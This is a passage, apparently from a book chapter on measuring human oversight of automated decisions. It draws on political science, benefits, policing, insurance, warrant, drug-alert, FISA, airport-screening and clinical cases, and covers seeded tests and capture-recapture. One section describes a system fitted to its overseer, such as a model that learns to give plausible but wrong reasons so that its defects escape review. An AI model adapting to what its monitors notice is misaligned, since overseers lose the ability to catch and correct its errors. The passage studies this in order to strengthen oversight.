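So far we have treated the defect rate as a fixed property of the system. But people who expect to be stopped often change what they do beforehand, and when they do, effective oversight reduces the number of stops.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"* (Turner, 2023) explains that people exercise influence without a visible command when others adjust their behaviour to the reaction they expect. A foreign ministry may never openly change a policy because of public opinion, but it may have chosen that policy with public opinion in mind. Friedrich thought that parliaments exercised most of their power this way. Similarly, a vendor that expects a benefits office to reject unexplained refusals may fix its model before delivery, and the office will then have no such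 rejections in its log.

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran (1982) applied this kind of reasoning to the US Congress in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. They argued that successful control of regulatory agencies would look the same as what many scholars took for a loss of control: Congress seldom held oversight hearings, gave little thought to appointments and budgets, and often knew little about what the agencies did. Committees could reward cooperative agencies with money, influence appointments before any hearing took place, and have their staff keep an informal watch. Hearings were a punishment, a "club behind the door", and the better they worked as a threat, the less often Congress would need to hold them.

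Both theories predicted few hearings, so counting hearings could not decide between them. Weingast and Moran therefore looked for a situation where the predictions differed, and published the full analysis as *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983). If Congress controlled the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the commission's choice of cases should change when its overseers' preferences changed, whereas an independent commission's choice should not.

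Weingast and Moran measured those preferences with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. Between 1964 and 1976, the more the Senate subcommittee responsible for the FTC favoured consumer activism, the larger the share of cases the commission brought under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer protection law, and the smaller the share it brought under an older law protecting small businesses. Almost the whole subcommittee changed after the 1976 election, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted some of the FTC's most controversial work. Commentators thought Congress had finally started paying attention to a runaway agency, but Weingast and Moran concluded that a new subcommittee was reversing the old one's policy.

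Weingast and Moran's evidence is better than a count of hearings, but a change in public mood could have moved both the senators and the commission. The FTC also did not promptly do what the senators wanted after 1977, which is how an independent agency would behave. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to cases already under way and perhaps to a stubborn chairman. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the delay.

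### Can this excuse any inactivity?

If interventions count as evidence of control, and their absence counts as evidence that the threat of intervention is working, then an overseer who has done nothing can still claim to be in control. Whittington and Carpenter (2003), in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, object to how scholars had come to read a lack of active oversight as legislative success. They add that both sides of the debate had neglected a third possibility, that Congress is acquiescing to an executive with its own power base rather than giving up its power or getting its way.

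A benefits reviewer who signs a doubtful refusal because stopping it would mean paperwork is acquiescing in the same way. This reviewer is paying attention, and the vendor isn't trying to please them. Whittington and Carpenter also quote the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that the control keeping legislators happy may not be the reason agencies behave as they do. Similarly, the model in the benefits office may make good decisions regardless of oversight.

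The two readings of a quiet log lead to different predictions, so an organisation that claims its quiet log reflects strong oversight can be asked for evidence. In one test, which follows Weingast and Moran, if the claim is true, the overseen party's behaviour should change when the overseer's demands change, preferably before the first rejection. If the benefits office announces that it will no longer accept refusals based on a single payslip and the vendor does nothing, the vendor wasn't anticipating the office's reactions.

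Another test is to openly withdraw oversight from a randomly chosen part of the work, where mistakes are easy to reverse. If the threat of a stop was preventing defects, they should become more common there. If they don't, the good results had another cause, though a short trial could miss a slow decline.

The threat also has to be real. Congress could show that it was able to punish agencies because it had punished the FTC. An overseer who has never stopped anything would need a test to show that they can.

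### Three reasons for a falling intervention rate

Organisations often watch the intervention rate over time, and a fall looks like progress. Suppose that the overseer from case A stopped 50 actions in the first 10,000 and 32 in the next 10,000. Here are three ways it could have happened:

| | Before | Better system | Tired overseer | System fitted to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
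| Defects stopped | 27 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Defects missed | 3 | 1 | 13 | 21 |
| Sound actions stopped | 23 | 23 | 15 | 23 |
| Total stops | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 90% | 57% | 30% |

In the first explanation, the developers fixed two-thirds of the defects and the overseer is as careful as before. In the second, the system hasn't changed, but the overseer properly examines fewer actions and so stops fewer of every kind.

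In the third and least obvious case, the system makes as many mistakes as before, but the overseer now doesn't notice 20 of the 30. This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers use the overseer's rejections to decide what to correct, they will remove the defects the overseer can see and leave the others. Corrections can also replace a visible mistake with a hidden one, as when a model that used to omit its reasons learns to supply plausible but wrong ones. This is a harmful form of anticipated reactions, in which the system has adapted to what the overseer notices instead of what the overseer wants.

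Grading the stops would give some warning of the tired overseer, since 17 of 32 were correct in that case and only nine of 32 in the other two. Grading can't distinguish the better system from the fitted one, because their stopped actions are identical. A random check of 200 approvals wouldn't help much either, because it would find no defects about 98 per cent of the time with the better system, 77 per cent with the tired overseer and 65 per cent with the fitted system. The experts would also need a different method from the overseer's, or they would miss the same 21 defects the overseer missed.

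The same three explanations could apply when developers interrupt a coding agent less often than they used to. Because natural misses are so rare, choosing between the explanations usually takes less work with seeded tests than with thousands of random checks, as long as the planted defects include kinds the overseer hasn't been catching.

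## What do approval rates, override rates and review times show in practice?

Poland began profiling unemployed people with an algorithm in 2014. A job centre clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2 per cent of unemployed people got profile I, 65 per cent profile II and 33 per cent profile III. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, explains that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal.

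Clerks could change a profile, but they changed only about 0.6 per cent of them, according to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015. The share of errors they corrected can't be higher than the share of profiles they changed divided by the share that were wrong. If 5 per cent of the profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors, but if only half a per cent were wrong, they may have corrected them all. Even if every change had moved somebody out of profile III, the clerks would have moved fewer than one in 50 of the people in it.

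The count of changes may also have missed some disagreement. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, so clerks who expected a bad result could have picked a different answer to get the profile they wanted without overriding anything. Clerks who agreed with the software may have had reasons unrelated to the case. *How Context Matters*, a study of Polish caseworkers, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how caseworkers supervised the algorithm. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis for the profiling.

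### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess whether a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers 35 questions, and the software gives a score on a five-step scale from negligible to extreme. Police send patrols and monitor the man's movements when the score is higher, but do little more than make follow-up calls when it is lower.

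Police officers left about 95 per cent of VioGén's risk scores unchanged, according to a 2014 study cited in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation also appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Both figures predate VioGén-2, which the government introduced with the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025).

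An officer may leave a score unchanged without agreeing with it. Under the rules that Eticas describes, officers can raise a score but can't lower it, so an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it alone. Eticas also writes at one point that 95 per cent of officers chose not to alter the score. That is different from saying that 95 per cent of scores were left unaltered, because a few sceptical officers could make most of the changes while the others accept every score.

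The outcomes are more informative. According to the interior ministry, about 8 per cent of women with a negligible score and 14 per cent of those with a low score later reported further harm. The Times examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment, and found that 55 had a negligible or low score. The ministry objects that some of these killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that others involved a different partner.

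In 2024, VioGén put 83 per cent of active cases in the low-risk groups. If the scores were worthless, we would expect about 81 of the 98 women to have been in those groups, but 55 were. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases cover different years, but it suggests that the scores carry some information and that officers have a reason to take them seriously. A score can still be badly wrong about one woman, and the officer's judgement matters most in those cases.

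One case shows where the checking failed. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. A police report noted that Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home, and neighbours told the Times that the police had not interviewed them. The officer who accepted the rating may have had no grounds for changing it because the police had not collected the information that would have cast doubt on it.

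A second overseer doesn't help much if both rely on the same score. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible VioGén risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately.

### Doctors who signed refusals in batches

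Review times can reveal something about how people reach their decisions, which approval rates can't. In March 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described how the health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. A system called PxDx compared the treatment with the diagnosis and marked mismatches for refusal. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that the doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

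Individual review times can differ widely from the average. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, which is enough time to spend two minutes on each of 3,000 claims and none on the other 297,000. But the doctors can't have spent a full minute on more than 2 per cent of the claims, because 6,000 one-minute reviews would take all 100 hours.

We can make a similar argument without relying on the 1.2-second figure. According to ProPublica, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If this doctor worked 40 eight-hour days in that time and did nothing else, each claim would have had 9.5 seconds on average, and at most 16 per cent could have had a full minute.

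Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that its refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. The review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop patients from getting care, and doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. These points help in judging how much harm the system could do, but not how carefully the medical directors examined the refusals, because the software paid the 94 per cent without involving them. It would be more useful to know how often a medical director declined to sign a refusal that the software proposed, but neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's article gives that figure.

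Appeals wouldn't fill the gap. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. One person who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Most people with a claim of that size would probably have given up by then.

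Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, according to the docket in Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al*. In its answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary but denied that it was an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. It also said that the medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That is a much lighter review than reading a patient's file.

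In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs, but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to go ahead. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let those claims proceed in light of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs request class certification by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. It had not yet decided how long the doctors spent on the claims or whether that was long enough. A similar case was under way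 in Connecticut.

Cigna's managers also used time records to judge the doctors. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day, a former medical director, said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy. Day was catching mistakes in the files nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or body part. One nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient instead of the baby, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. Day said that her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. Her account suggests that the company treated the extra minutes as a fault even when they prevented an error, but it doesn't establish how other doctors worked.

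### Judges who approved warrants within a minute

Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley studied more than 33,000 electronic search warrants in Utah for *Unwarranted Warrants?* (Harvard Law Review, 2025). Judges approved over 98 per cent of the warrants, and over 93 per cent on first submission. The median review took three minutes. In about one case in ten, the judge opened, reviewed and approved the application in 60 seconds or less.

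The approval rate alone is compatible with careful police officers who apply only when they have good evidence. The review times put some pressure on that explanation, because they limit how much the judges can have read. In a 2019 review of reading research, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, the times above allow for the following:

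| Time on one case | Words a typical adult could read |
|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds (average for Cigna's PxDx refusals, according to ProPublica) | 5 |
| 9.5 seconds (upper estimate for one Cigna doctor) | 38 |
| 60 seconds (upper limit for the fastest tenth of Utah warrants) | 238 |
| 3 minutes (median for Utah warrants) | 714 |

If an organisation claims that its reviewers read a two-page document before signing, but the log shows they spent five seconds on it, the claim is false. A short time can disprove a claimed review because every review takes some minimum time. Enough time is necessary for a careful review but doesn't guarantee one. A judge who took three minutes over a review may have spent two of them on the phone, or may have read every word without asking whether the evidence was any good.

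Whether a short review time disproves real review depends on what the reviewer had to do. A judge who has sent an application back to have one address corrected can properly approve the new version in 20 seconds. Comparing two codes takes less time than reading a medical history, so Cigna's narrow description of the task matters. If that description is right, a few seconds might be enough, but then the company can't present the signature as a doctor's assessment of the patient.

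An investigator also has to know what the recorded review time covers. It is too short if the judge read a paper copy or discussed the case with the officer before opening the file, and too long if the judge left the file open over lunch. An organisation can therefore answer criticism of a short time with evidence of the unrecorded work, such as notes or an earlier draft with comments. A long time alone doesn't prove that the judge was paying attention.

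Median review times are particularly easy to misread. Three minutes might be enough for a short, routine application, and half of the reviews took longer. But the median doesn't show whether the long applications got the long reviews. A judge who spends three minutes on every application may barely read the complicated ones, so it would be more useful to compare each review time with the length of the application.

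### Clinicians who override most drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software shows the opposite pattern, in which clinicians reject most of its warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. In a 2006 review of the research, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts.

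In their 2014 paper, *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts to clinicians treating outpatients and had experts grade a sample of the overrides. The clinicians overrode 52.6 per cent of the alerts, so they were not simply deferring to the computer. About half of the graded overrides were appropriate.

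Two kinds of alert make the problem with override rates very clear:

| Kind of alert | Overridden | Overrides that experts considered appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts, but an auditor who saw only the override rates would conclude that they had handled both kinds equally well. Allergy alerts often concern an old or mild reaction, or a drug that the patient has since taken safely. A doctor who has learned to dismiss such alerts might also dismiss useful ones out of habit, although we can't tell from the two percentages whether this happened.

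Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) studied 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged about 82 per cent of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The mix of alerts was different from that in Nanji's study, so the higher share of appropriate overrides doesn't necessarily mean that intensive care doctors pay more attention than the clinicians Nanji studied.

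There is also direct evidence that repetition makes people less responsive. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting an automated reminder about good practice fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. Some of the later reminders may have been less useful. But if clinicians dismissed some only because so many had come before, a higher override rate would mean less oversight.

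In Spain, it is easier to leave the score alone, while in a hospital it is usually easier to override the alert and carry on with the order. Inattentive people tend to do whatever is easiest, so inattention can produce a low override rate in Spain and a high one in a hospital.

### The court that almost never said no

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the US government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers. Usually only the government appears before it. Between 1979 and 2012, the court approved almost 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen, and critics called it a rubber stamp. For 2012, the Justice Department reported 1,856 applications and no refusals, though the court changed the proposed order in 40 cases.

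The presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in two letters to senators in 2013. In the first, he explained that the government normally submits a draft about a week before it wants a decision. The court's lawyers examine the draft and ask questions, and a judge may indicate that the application will fail as it stands. The government can then revise the application or withhold it, and the annual statistics cover only the final versions. In the second letter, Walton reported that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters from July to September 2013, not counting corrections of typing errors.

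The refusal rate therefore understates how often the court intervened, because many interventions came at a stage that the published figures left out. The new figure has weaknesses too. The court did the counting itself, over three months that began just after Edward Snowden's leaks had drawn worldwide attention to it. Substantive changes also may not be improvements, so somebody would have to grade them, as Nanji and colleagues graded the overrides, to find out what they achieved.

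Even a very demanding judge can question only what the application contains. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's election campaign. The court had approved all four. The inspector general then audited the FBI's "Woods files" to see whether the problem was more widespread. Agents must compile one of these files for each application, with a document to support every factual statement. The court doesn't normally see the files, so it relies on the FBI to have checked the facts.

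The inspector general chose 29 applications from eight FBI field offices and published the first results in March 2020. The FBI couldn't find the Woods files for four of them. The auditors found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application. Earlier internal reviews had also found problems in 39 of 42 applications, even though the field offices knew in advance which ones the reviewers would check and had time to look for missing documents.

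These results changed the meaning of the court's 24.4 per cent. The judges and their lawyers may well have asked good questions, but about statements that nobody had properly verified. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the court had causal power but lacked some of the epistemic access it needed. A higher rate of changes wouldn't have solved this unless the questions had led someone to open the files.

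However, the number of errors made the applications look worse than they turned out to be. The inspector general's first audit compared statements with the files and did not assess how much each error mattered. By the full report in September 2021, the Justice Department had told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and classed four as material, meaning they could have affected the court's decision. In 2020, when the department had found only two material errors, the FBI said that neither had undermined the court's findings of probable cause. The FBI and the department had an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible that many of the errors were wrong dates or missing paperwork.

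The 2021 report also found more than 400 failures to follow the Woods procedures in the 29 applications. Among more than 7,000 other applications from January 2015 to March 2020, the FBI had identified at least 179 with missing or incomplete Woods files. In those cases, an auditor can no longer rely on the file alone to check what the agents verified. Even a complete Woods file would show only whether the statements in an application had support, not whether the FBI had left out a relevant fact. Such omissions were one of the main problems with the applications to monitor Page.

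## How can one find out what an overseer would have caught?

The inspector general could find the errors in the FBI's applications because agents had already made them. An organisation whose system rarely fails has few past errors to study, and random checks are slow. It can learn faster by planting defects, deliberately making the system worse, or studying an accidental fault. It can also give two reviewers the same files, or randomly vary whether a person sees the machine's advice. Each method produces evidence about missed defects but relies on assumptions that can be wrong.

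### Threat image projection at airports

Airports run seeded tests on a huge scale. Security screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to between 1 and 4 per cent of these images. When a screener suspects an item and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether it added the item. If it did, the screener examines the image again without the item. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag further. The software records a hit or a miss for every item it added.

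TIP also gives screeners practice. Real bombs are extremely rare in baggage, and people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see, which psychologists call the target prevalence effect. Planted images make targets more common. The hit rate therefore measures how well screeners work with TIP switched on, and they might do worse without it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. In the earlier years, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups.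 The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a longer test:

new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the old reliability and *k* is how many times longer the test becomes. Going from 100 images to 200 raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, while 0.9 takes nearly 400. The formula matched the airport's data well.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fake images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did better on planted images were also more likely to find the real items, with about 1.5 times the odds for each standard deviation increase in hit rate.

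Screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than they found of the planted ones. The odds of success in the most complex covert tests were also about an eighth of those in the simplest. A catch rate therefore means little unless we know how hard the defects were to find.

### What 45 catches out of 50 can show

Suppose the benefits office plants 50 defective files in a reviewer's normal work, and the reviewer stops 45. The estimated catch rate is 90 per cent. The Wilson interval, which suits small tests and proportions near 0 or 1, gives the uncertainty:

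(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.9, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is about 79 to 96 per cent.

That is easily precise enough to tell the careful overseer in case A from the mostly absent one in case B, who would probably stop only four or five of the 50 planted files.

Seeding also takes much less work. In case A, experts needed about 3,500 clean checks to show a catch rate of at least 80 per cent. With seeding, 70 planted defects are enough if the reviewer catches 63 of them, because the lower end of the interval is then about 81 per cent.

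The office can then estimate how many real defects got through. If the reviewer stopped 27 real defects and has a catch rate between 79 and 96 per cent, there were roughly 28 to 34 defects in total, so the reviewer missed roughly one to seven.

All this assumes that the planted defects resemble the real ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted files contain a payslip counted twice, and the other ten contain a misapplied rule about student grants. The reviewer catches all of the double-counted payslips but only half of the misapplied rules, for a total of 45. If misapplied rules account for half of the real defects, the true catch rate is about 75 per cent, which is below the bottom of the interval. Planting more files in the same proportions would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

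The office should also plant some files without faults to measure false stops, and it has to remove all test files from its interruption count. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the software was set to add test items to 2.9 per cent of bags. With a hit rate of 90 per cent, these tests would cause about 26 alarms per 1,000 bags. An organisation that left such stops in its log would be presenting its own tests as evidence of human control.

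Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends seeded tests to executives who rely on human oversight. He argues that if a company can't show its reviewers catching errors, it doesn't have a human in the loop. This goes too far, since an untested reviewer may be excellent, but the company has no good grounds for claiming that its reviewers are.

### Recognisable seeds and unfamiliar failures

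Overseers may learn to spot the seeds instead of the defects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some TIP images look artificial, which could undermine the method. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought that about a third of the images at one airport looked unrealistic. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, which replaced at least 10 per cent of its images a year, the average hit rate rose over the four years. The data can't show whether the screeners became better at their job or got to know the images.

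Careful test design can limit the problem. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of items representative of what screeners have to detect. Buser and colleagues advise airports to check the images for visible flaws and to replace the easy ones once the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent. A benefits office could copy its planted defects from successful appeals and give the files ordinary reference numbers. It could also ask reviewers afterwards to guess which files were tests. If they guess no better than chance, they probably weren't recognising the tests.

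A harder objection to answer is that nobody can plant a failure that nobody has thought of. A good score on guns, knives and bombs doesn't show how a screener would handle a weapon of an unfamiliar design. The office can get some idea by holding back certain kinds of defect from training and earlier tests, then planting them without warning. A reviewer who catches most of these is probably checking the files properly, not just looking for familiar mistakes. But someone had to think of the held-back kinds too, so the estimate doesn't cover every possible failure.

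### Surveillance and harm

Seeding puts people under constant observation, and the scores can affect their jobs. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose TIP score falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. For decisions about individuals, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images per screener in six months, depending on the period. In most periods about a quarter of the screeners they analysed hadn't seen enough images, and in the last period 82 per cent hadn't. An airport that penalised individuals on such data would often be penalising them for low scores that were due to chance.

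Pressure can also distort the work, since a nervous screener can raise their hit rate by flagging more bags. The airport's data couldn't show whether this happened, because the software kept only a total of other rejected bags, many of which contained oversized liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. An organisation can reduce both problems by telling staff that it plants defects but not when, by measuring false stops, and by using the results mainly to judge teams and working conditions. Reviewers would still be watched, but the organisation would have less reason to punish them for a few misses.

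Live seeding can also hurt people outside the organisation. A projected image of a bomb is harmless, but a planted refusal could reach a claimant, and a planted command could delete real files. The benefits office can avoid this by inventing the claimants and blocking the letters. A software company can use a copy of the system with nothing valuable on it. Where no such safeguard is possible, the organisation should run the test in a simulation and accept that people may behave differently there.

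Overseers may also draw the wrong conclusion from the tests. A reviewer who knows about the seeding might dismiss a real defect as another exercise, so reviewers have to treat every suspicious file as real. Buser and colleagues mention that screeners who only ever encounter projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it added no threat. Partly for this reason, they want airports to keep running covert tests with real objects.

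### Making the system worse on purpose

Another way to test overseers is to let the system deteriorate and see whether they notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues did this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

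Each participant judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90 per cent were correct in the first block, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they overrode it. They therefore caught 58 per cent of its errors and missed 42 per cent. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) cites older mammogram studies with similar results, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases.

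Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people alone. In the first block, participants scored 81 per cent, while the AI alone would have scored 90. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than participants had done before seeing its advice. Anyone who claims that oversight works should therefore say which standard they mean.

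Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said that they had noticed. Yet a log would have shown that participants overrode the AI much more often by the end. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten and participants were right 81 per cent of the time, which is possible only if they overrode between 9 and 29 per cent of its recommendations. In the last block they overrode 58 per cent. A hospital that tracked overrides across many doctors might have noticed the change even though few of the doctors did. It couldn't have told from the rise alone whether the AI or the doctors had got worse, but it would have had a good reason to find out.

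Half of the participants had to make their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice, and could then revise it. The researchers expected this "cognitive forcing" to help, but it didn't. In the last block, the participants who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's advice first. The initial diagnoses of those who decided first were about as accurate in every block, so on balance they must have abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. They also became less confident in their initial diagnoses, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they may have doubted themselves instead of the AI.

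Other evidence favours deciding first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The two results come from different tasks, and the gap in the heart-sound trial depends on ten recordings and 24 people per group, so it would be rash to conclude that deciding first does harm. Whether or not it does, an organisation that records the reviewer's answer both before and after the advice can count how often the answer changed from wrong to right and how often it changed from right to wrong.

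The trial has several limitations. Participants heard isolated recordings in a controlled setting, without a patient to examine or other clinical information. The AI failed quickly and completely, whereas real faults may be subtle or come and go. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, although the quality of the initial diagnoses stayed steady, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the main cause. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. But doctors at work have less time and more distractions, which could make faults harder to notice than in the trial.

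### A fault in a child-welfare score

When a system fails by accident, researchers can study what its overseers did. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 to help staff at its child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong information into some scores, for example by returning zeros for parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

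Staff often made up for the fault. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Among the investigated cases in that range, more than half of those with scores that were too low led the county to provide services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This supports the staff's judgement, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that staff turned down.

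The result was weaker for scores that were too high. The tool flagged its highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a flag. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases and 57 per cent of mistakenly flagged ones. They were therefore more likely to overrule a mistaken flag than a correct one, but they still followed most mistaken flags. Some investigations of mistakenly flagged cases may have been justified for other reasons, since staff investigated about 45 per cent of all cases.

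The hotline staff seem to have coped better than the physicians in the heart-sound trial, perhaps because they met Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access. Staff heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, including information the tool had got wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer employees would do as well.

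Staff could reach the right decision from the call and the records, so they could correct the outcome without realising that the tool was faulty. That protects the child in that case but doesn't alert the county to the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, but that they might also have trusted that information and looked less closely at the original records.

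A natural experiment like this avoids the artificiality of a laboratory, but researchers can't choose the errors. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study contains fewer tests of serious failure than its 11,802 cases might suggest. The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, partly because some information about the families had changed since the call. Such a study also requires the organisation to have kept, besides the final decisions, the output that people saw and enough data to work out what that output should have been.

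### Two reviewers with the same files

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake can catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This capture-recapture method also works for defects. Two reviewers examine the same files without seeing each other's verdicts, and the estimate is

total defects ≈ first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count ÷ number that both found.

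Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 defects, the second finds 15, and ten are the same. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The reviewers found 25 different defects between them, so they probably both missed about five. The estimate works because the second reviewer's 15 defects, which are real rather than planted, serve as a test of the first reviewer, who found ten of them, or 67 per cent.

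The method assumes that a reviewer is no more likely to find a defect if the other reviewer found it. Shared blind spots break this assumption. In the table, each reviewer finds 30 of 60 defects. In the left-hand column, they find them independently. In the right-hand column, half the defects are obvious and half are obscure, and each reviewer catches 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones.

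| | Independent reviewers | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects | 60 | 60 |
| Found by each reviewer | 30 | 30 |
| Found by both | 15 | about 25 |
| Estimated defects | 60 | 36 |
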